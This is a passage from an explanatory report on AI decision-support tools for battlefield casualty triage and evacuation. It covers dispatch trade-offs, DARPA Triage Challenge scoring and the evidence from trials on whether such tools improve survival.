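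| Casualty | Moved now (N) | Moved later (L) | Attempt fails (F) | Go now if success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belly wound, short wait | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 76% |
| Belly wound, wait until nightfall | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 38% |
| Thigh wound, tourniquet holding | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 93% |

A very risky trip can be worth taking for the soldier with the belly wound if the alternative is a long wait. For the soldier with the thigh wound, almost any added danger is a reason to wait, although that will change if the tourniquet has to stay on for hours. Software that applied one safety threshold to every trip would keep the first soldier waiting too long or send the second too early.

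The survival figures are the hardest values to obtain. Armies could estimate p from records of past trips, but they would need separate evidence on whether earlier evacuation lowers deaths, and by how much. If the survival figures are guesses, the display should label them that way and let the medic change them. The formula also covers only one patient, so it leaves out the others a robot could no longer fetch if it were destroyed on a risky trip.

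### Holding a vehicle back

The simplest way to assign vehicles is to send the nearest free one to the most urgent casualty waiting. Medics can understand this rule and check it on a map. But it doesn't account for people who may be wounded in the next few minutes.

A more advanced dispatch algorithm includes them. It treats evacuation as a series of decisions and scores each possible assignment by

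value = benefit to the present casualty + expected benefit of the vehicles left for later casualties.

Sending the nearest vehicle is equivalent to ignoring the second term. To estimate that term, the algorithm needs forecasts of where casualties will occur, how badly hurt they will be and when each vehicle will be free again. Based on this estimate, it may leave the nearest vehicle idle and send one from further away.

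Suppose the soldier with the thigh wound is waiting and robot A can reach him in 10 minutes, robot B in 25. A second platoon nearby is under attack. If someone there is urgently wounded, A could reach that casualty in 10 minutes, but B would need 40. Sending B to the thigh wound costs that soldier 15 minutes. If the chance of an urgent casualty in the second platoon is c, and a minute's delay does w times as much harm to that casualty as to the soldier with the thigh wound, the algorithm should hold A back when

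c × w × 30 > 15.

With w = 5, it should do so whenever c is above 10%. If c is 20%, the expected saving is equivalent to 30 minutes of the first soldier's time, twice the 15 minutes he loses.

The medic beside him may still reject the advice, and with some reason. When the chance of an urgent casualty is 20%, none appears in four cases out of five, and the medic sees only that a patient waited while a robot stood idle. Advice that is right on average can therefore look wrong most of the time. Medics who see this often enough may start to ignore the advice, as with false alarms. They would also have to answer for harm to a patient they know, while the benefit would go to someone who has not yet been wounded.

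The medic may also have better information than the algorithm. If the tourniquet has slipped since the last report, the soldier is no longer a priority case who can wait, but the algorithm is still using the old category. The forecast for the second platoon may also be wrong. At w = 5, the advice reverses if the true chance of an urgent casualty is 5% rather than 20%, and no one can estimate that chance precisely during an attack.

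If medics learn that "priority" casualties get the slower robot, some may report them as urgent to get the faster one. This would help their own patient at first, but it would make the triage data less reliable for everyone and cause the overtriage the system was meant to prevent. A coordinator could reduce the temptation by telling the medic why there is a delay, when it will end and what new information could change the decision. The medic's screen might read: "Robot B in 25 minutes. Robot A held for a platoon under attack until 14:20. Report any change in bleeding."

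## Testing whether the tool improves decisions and survival

Good advice can look wrong most of the time, so a medic who has seen a few evacuations can't tell whether the tool helps. An army has to test the tool, and the results will depend on what the testers measure.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| What testers measure | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
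|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | The software recognizes injuries or signs in data like the test data | Whether anyone decides better because of it |
| User preference | People are willing to use the tool | Whether they are right to |
| Decision accuracy and time | People choose the right category more often, or sooner | Whether the right casualty gets the vehicle |
| Who leaves first | Scarce places go to those who need them most | Whether arriving earlier changes what happens to them |
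| Deaths and disability | Casualties do better | Which part of the system made the difference |

Most published tests of these tools belong in the first three rows. ATRACT's 85.7% is classifier accuracy, and the finding that 85% of choices favored an aligned AI measures preference. The online experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues measured decisions. Halme and colleagues measured whether robots got through, not survival.

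An improvement in one row may not carry over to the next. Suppose a tool correctly moves ten lightly hurt soldiers from priority to routine, which adds ten correct categories out of 40. If the next vehicle has two places and the same two people still take them, nobody reaches a surgeon sooner. Correcting the category of the soldier with the belly wound would add only one correct category, but it could save his life.

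### Three years of the DARPA Triage Challenge

The DARPA Triage Challenge, which ended in November 2026, is the closest thing to a large field test. Its robots and drones were not allowed to touch the actors and manikins they assessed. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) barred team members from helping the software find or classify a casualty, even by confirming a category it proposed.

The courses became harder each year. DARPA (2026) lists no hidden casualties for the first event, partly hidden ones for the second and some fully hidden ones for the third. The first took place in Perry, Georgia, in 2024, with a crash site, a convoy ambush and a battlefield, according to DARPA (2024). The second, a year later, used a crashed transport aircraft and a night ambush. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives these scores for the six leading teams of 2025:

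| Team | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DART | 92.5 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 73.0 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 84.0 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 30.5 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 40.5 | 387 |
| Chiron | 62.0 | 357 |

The two years used different scales, so the higher numbers do not mean that the robots improved. For nearly every team, the 2024 score is also the average of only its best two runs out of three, whereas a medic would have to rely on the tool in its bad runs too. Chiron's runs scored 71, 53 and 28, which gave it 62, while the average of all three is about 51.

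Nor do the 2025 totals show how many bleeding casualties a team found. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a correct answer on severe hemorrhage earned 4 points and a wrong one cost 2. If one casualty in five is bleeding severely, a program that always answers "absent" earns an average of

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 points,

or 70% of the maximum for that question, without detecting a single hemorrhage.

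Medics first worked with the machines in 2025, at what DARPA (2025) calls a special event. That year's scores cover only the machines' reports, so they don't show whether the medics did better with the machines.

The final took place at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. The rules let the four best teams from the qualifying rounds work with medics in two daytime and two night runs. Each team's best day score and best night score counted, and the top two teams then met in a championship of one run each. Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, won the grand prize of $1.5 million. The scenario was a tornado that had just struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties, some trapped in basements or slumped in cars. RoboScout used custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged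 Spot robots.

DARPA's results page gives no scores for the final, so the size of RoboScout's lead is unclear. The championship was a single run, so luck could have decided the result if it was close.

### How the final was scored

The machines had a ten-minute head start. The medics then entered the course with phones mounted on their vests, which showed where the casualties were and which ones the software considered urgent. From that moment, casualties with life-threatening injuries began to deteriorate on a preset timetable. Five measures made up the score:

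| Weight | Measure | Whose work it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Locating casualties quickly, with few false reports | Machines |
| 25% | Putting them in the right first-pass category quickly | Machines |
| 20% | Severely injured casualties treated in time | Medics, guided by machines |
| 15% | Correct evacuation priority near the end of the run | Machines, with any updates from medics |
| 15% | Choosing the right casualties for the first vehicles | Machines, with any updates from medics |

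The location score rewards speed. The scoring program checks every five seconds how many casualties the machines have found and calculates

S = Σ(Lᵢ − 0.5·Kᵢ) / (C·T),

where Lᵢ is the number found by check i, Kᵢ the number of false reports by then, C the number of casualties and T the number of checks. The score can't fall below zero. In the runs with medics, this measure covers 25 minutes, so a casualty found after five minutes earns 80% of the available credit. A false report at the same moment takes away half as much. The triage score works in the same way over 15 minutes.

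A casualty counts as "treated" if a medic arrives with enough time left to treat the injuries, whether or not the medic would have chosen the right treatment. This measures whether the system sends medics to the right people soon enough, but it has only a fifth of the weight in the score. Suppose two teams do equally well on evacuation. One team's medics reach 80% of the dying casualties in time, and its machines score 50% for location and triage. The other team's medics reach only 40%, but its machines score 70%. The second team wins by two points, although it treated half as many dying people.

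Teams also received 15 extra points if their machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time, as many as they could earn by reaching three-quarters of the dying casualties. DARPA has good reason to encourage autonomy, since a medic has no time to steer robots. But a buyer who wants to know how many casualties a tool would help still needs a separate treatment figure.

The challenge is unusual because it scores evacuation. Before each run, teams learned that the first vehicles had between 4 and 12 places, and they had to name the casualties who would fill them. Teams earned the bonus only for casualties with evacuation priority 1. But DARPA defines evacuation priority by alertness and the ability to walk. Priority 1 means unresponsive but alive, and priority 2 means abnormal speech and movement. Priority 3 is for alert casualties who can't walk, and priority 4 is for alert casualties who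 can walk and for the dead.

By these definitions, the soldier with the thigh wound is priority 3. The soldier with the belly wound is also priority 3 while he is still talking normally, or priority 4 if he can stand. Internal bleeding doesn't make him urgent on the first pass either, because DARPA counts a hemorrhage as severe only if a camera could see the blood. A system that recognized his condition and ranked him first would lose points. The definitions suit a competition because an actor can pretend to be confused but can't produce a failing pulse. But they also make a high evacuation score weak evidence of how well a system ranks the casualties for whom the order matters most.

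### The missing comparison

DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* states that the goal of these runs is to determine how the machines can help medics sort casualties more accurately and quickly. To determine this, DARPA would need to know how the same medics perform without machines, but the rules for the final include no such run. RoboScout beat other teams of medics and machines, but it is unknown whether it would have beaten two medics without machines, who could have walked in at the start instead of waiting ten minutes.

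DARPA did use people for a narrower comparison, between a person's assessment and a machine's. At a workshop in March 2026, a first responder examined an actor with mock injuries, and the photo caption in Flacks (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge*, describes this as a critical benchmark for judging the machines' assessments. The comparison doesn't test whether medics do better with the machine than without it, and the caption gives no results. DARPA's *The Benefits of Human-Machine Teaming in Battlefield Triage* (2026), a notice for a short video, mentions "improving patient outcomes" but also gives no data.

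### Trials in which people used such tools

Smaller trials have made the comparison that DARPA left out, but none took place in combat, and their tools were simpler than the ones in the challenge.

Extra information usually takes extra time. Jain, Sibley and colleagues randomly assigned 40 paramedic students at a simulated road crash to work with or without a drone (*Comparison of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Technology-Assisted Triage versus Standard Practice in Triaging Casualties by Paramedic Students in a Mass-Casualty Incident Scenario*, 2018). Those with the drone took about three and a half minutes longer to finish, both by day and by night. Both groups put every casualty in the right triage category, so the scenario was too easy to show whether a drone improves accuracy. The drone let students direct the walking wounded before anyone reached the scene, which could matter more when the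 scene is under fire.

Follmann, Ohligs and colleagues (2019) found a large gain in accuracy, again at the cost of time, in *Technical Support by Smart Glasses During a Mass Casualty Incident*. In this randomized simulation, 31 paramedics each had 12 patients to sort:

| Support | Correct categories | Average time per patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 16.6 seconds |
| Glasses showing the triage steps | 92% | 37.0 seconds |
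| Glasses with a video link to a senior physician | 90% | 35.0 seconds |

At these rates, a medic with 40 casualties would categorize about 23 correctly in 11 minutes without support, and 37 in 25 minutes with the steps on display. The extra accuracy is worth the wait for most casualties, but not for someone bleeding from an artery who is assessed last. That is a reason to keep a very quick first pass for heavy bleeding and use the glasses on the second. The glasses displayed a fixed set of steps and no AI assessment, so part of the benefit may come from following any written procedure. A printed card might have achieved much of it, but the trial did not include one.

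The strongest trial took place with real patients. In *Trauma Resuscitation Errors and Computer-Assisted Decision Support*, Fitzgerald, Cameron and colleagues (2011) tested a system in a Melbourne trauma center that displayed prompts during the first 30 minutes of treatment. The prompts came from fixed rules rather than machine learning. The team needed to make a critical decision every 72 seconds on average. The researchers reviewed video recordings and counted each departure from the center's treatment rules as an error:

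| Group | Patients | Errors per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system arrived | 300 | 2.53 |
| Randomized to no prompts | 436 | 2.30 |
| Randomized to prompts | 435 | 2.13 |

Error-free resuscitations rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. Patients also needed less blood and had fewer complications from the treatment of shock. The main results do not include a fall in deaths, but with 435 patients in each group and a death rate of 10%, the trial could have reliably detected only a drop to about 5% or lower.

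The first group shows why a buyer should insist on a comparison with patients treated at the same time without the tool. Errors per patient were 0.40 lower than in the period before the system, but only 0.17 lower than among patients treated at the same time without prompts. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore also occurred in patients who never had the prompts, perhaps because staff knew cameras were recording them, or perhaps by chance.

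Newer controlled tests of AI in trauma care have mostly used simulated or recorded cases, as Mastrianni and colleagues did. These tests measure decisions, so they don't show how much a better evacuation decision helps the patient.

### Does faster evacuation save lives?

The best-known evidence comes from the US golden-hour order of 2009. Kotwal, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of a Golden Hour Policy*, compared US casualties in Afghanistan before and after it:

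| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median helicopter transport time | 90 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Transported within 60 minutes | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Killed in action (died before reaching a hospital) | 16.0% | 9.9% |
| Died of wounds after reaching one | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Deaths among all casualties | 13.7% | 7.6% |

The researchers estimated from the trend that 359 more soldiers survived than would have without the policy. The flat rate of deaths in hospital isn't evidence against the policy, because helicopters may have brought in people who would previously have died on the way. Hospitals would then have received more severely wounded patients, so the rate could have stayed flat even if care improved.

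But this is a before-and-after comparison, like the first row of the Melbourne table, and much else changed over the same years. More soldiers carried tourniquets and knew how to use them. Helicopter crews began giving transfusions. The army opened more surgical facilities, which shortened flights and put more surgeons in the country. The enemy's weapons and the pattern of wounds changed too. Howard, Kotwal and colleagues (2019) later analyzed Afghanistan and Iraq and linked about 44% of the total fall in deaths to tourniquets, transfusion and fast transport combined (*Use of Combat Casualty Care Data to Assess the US Military Trauma System During the Afghanistan and Iraq Conflicts*).

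Comparing fast and slow evacuations within the same war avoids some of these problems. Among the critically injured, 25.7% of those transported within an hour were killed in action, against 30.2% of those whose transport took longer. This difference remained significant after adjustment for injury severity and period, but it is much smaller than the before-and-after figures suggest. The comparison could still mislead, because evacuations are often slow due to fighting or bad weather, either of which can harm casualties in other ways. Crews may also hurry most for those closest to death, which would make speed look less useful than it is.

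In the same data, 6.8% of critically injured casualties who received blood were killed in action, against 51.0% of those who did not. Blood does save lives, but part of this difference arises because casualties had to live long enough to receive it. A study could overstate a triage tool's benefit in the same way if it compared casualties who had a complete digital assessment with those who didn't, since some of the latter would have died before anyone could finish one.

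The 60-minute order made evacuation faster for nearly everyone by adding helicopters and hospitals, but a ranking tool adds no vehicles, so it moves one casualty forward by moving another back. It saves lives only if the first gains more from the earlier trip than the second loses by waiting.

### A ceiling on the number of lives

Eastridge, Mabry and colleagues (2012), in *Death on the Battlefield (2001–2011)*, examined 4,596 US combat deaths. They found that 87.3% occurred before the casualty reached a hospital, and reviewers judged 75.7% of those not survivable. For every 100 deaths, that gives:

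- about 66 before hospital, from injuries that nobody could have treated in time
- about 21 before hospital, from injuries that were potentially survivable
- about 13 in hospital

No triage tool can help the 66. Such a tool is mainly meant to help the 21, though a few of the 13 might also have lived if they had arrived sooner. Bleeding accounted for about 91% of the potentially survivable deaths, and about two-thirds of that bleeding was in the trunk. The soldier with the belly wound is therefore typical of those whom faster evacuation could save, but cameras and worn sensors are most likely to miss casualties like him.

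This ceiling reflects conditions in Iraq and Afghanistan, where American helicopters flew with little opposition, so casualties rarely waited many hours. Where drones keep vehicles away until nightfall, more people will die of wounds that a surgeon could have repaired, and evacuating them in a good order could save a larger share.

### Why survival trials are scarce

Suppose an army wants to know whether a tool reduces deaths among casualties from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs

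n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

casualties in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200.

The trial would need about 6,400 casualties, or about 3,200 in each group. The Israeli military recorded 2,984 in the first nine months of its 2023–24 war, too few for even one group. An army would have to give the tool to some units and not others, since a medic can't easily use it for every second casualty. Casualties in the same unit share medics, terrain and enemies, so each adds less information than a casualty from a different unit would. With 20 casualties per unit and a modest correlation of 0.02 between them, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38, to about 4,400 per group.

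Even these figures are optimistic, because a tool could not be expected to cut the death rate from 10% to 8%. Among 1,000 casualties, that would mean preventing 20 of 100 deaths. Only about 21 of the 100 would be potentially survivable deaths before hospital, so the tool would have to prevent nearly all of these, or well over half of these and the hospital deaths combined. If it prevented four of the 21, the death rate would fall from 10% to 9.6%, and the trial would need about 87,000 casualties per group. Kotwal and colleagues' data covered 21,089 casualties in total, from more than 12 years of war.

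A trial needs far fewer observations if it measures an outcome closer to the decision, such as whether the most urgent casualty leaves first. If that happens in 60% of exercises without the tool and 75% with it, the same sample-size formula gives about 150 exercises per group, which an army can run in peacetime.

Armies could still gather some evidence on survival in wartime. If they can't equip every unit at once, they could choose at random which units receive the tool first and compare them with those still waiting, without delaying the rollout. They could measure deaths and the time to a first blood transfusion or to surgery. The results probably would not show conclusively whether the tool improves survival, but they would be much harder to misread than those of another before-and-after comparison.

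### A test that a buyer could demand

Until such evidence exists, a buyer has to rely on exercises, and can insist that they include the conditions in which a tool is most likely to do harm. The same medics and coordinators should work through different but equally difficult scenarios in each condition, in random order:

| Condition | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| No AI | Provide the radio, the map and raw drone video, but no marks, rankings or advice |
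| Tool working normally | Let it run on live sensors, with actors who move, lie face down and give confused answers |
| Seeded errors | Hide some urgent flags and give some casualties the wrong category |
| Degraded links | Delay updates, corrupt positions, then switch the tool off partway through |
| Tired users | Repeat the exercise after a night without sleep |

The group without AI should still have the drone. If one group has a drone and AI and the other has neither, a good result may come entirely from the drone's aerial view, which the army could buy more cheaply without the AI. A third group with only ordinary equipment would show what the drone adds.

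Seeded errors must include both missed casualties and wrong categories, since a fix for one may not work for the other. Participants should know that the tool can be wrong, but not in which cases. Testers should also have other medics assess the same casualties without AI, to isolate the harm done by bad advice. Each scenario needs at least one casualty like the soldier with the belly wound, whose early readings are normal, even if this means telling the medic what a real pulse would have felt like. The buyer can then use measurements from these runs to calculate the tool's break-even accuracy.

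The DARPA challenge is too easy a test of communication links because its listed difficulties include smoke, darkness, rubble and explosions, but not jamming. After switching the tool off, testers should time how long the medic takes to sort the casualties again. They can also freeze the exercise once to test situational awareness. When users are tired, testers should score a second task, such as answering the radio, because fatigue may affect that task first.

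Scoring the order of evacuation takes some care. The obvious method is to compare the order chosen with an ideal order and count the differences, but that treats a harmless swap and a fatal one alike. It is better for a panel of surgeons to set a deadline for each casualty before the exercise and then count who arrives late. Suppose the soldier with the belly wound has to reach the aid station within 40 minutes, the one with the thigh wound within 110 and the one with the broken forearm within 240. A robot that carries one person at a time delivers them after 22, 64 and 106 minutes:

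| Order | Pairs in the wrong order | Who arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Belly, thigh, forearm | 0 | Nobody |
| Belly, forearm, thigh | 1 | Nobody |
| Thigh, belly, forearm | 1 | Belly wound, by 24 minutes |

The second and third orders contain the same number of mistakes, but only the third could result in a death. Scoring by deadlines also accounts for vehicle capacity. If one ambulance had room for all three casualties, every order would correctly score the same.

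The buyer should set the pass mark before the first run. A reasonable one is that fewer urgent casualties arrive late with the tool than without it under normal conditions, and that no more arrive late when the tool is wrong, cut off or used by tired people. The second part is harder to prove because a small test can easily miss harm. The buyer should also decide beforehand how much extra lateness would be unacceptable, and run enough exercises to rule it out. About 30 teams doing five runs each would give 150 runs per condition, though runs by the same team are not fully independent.

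The supplier should not choose the scenarios or drop the worst runs. The contract should require publication of every run, including those the testers had to abandon, and should tie the result to one version of the software. BATDOK is updated every two weeks, and at that rate a tool could change between passing the test and reaching its first unit. After any change to the model or its alarm limits, testers should repeat at least the no-AI and seeded-error runs.
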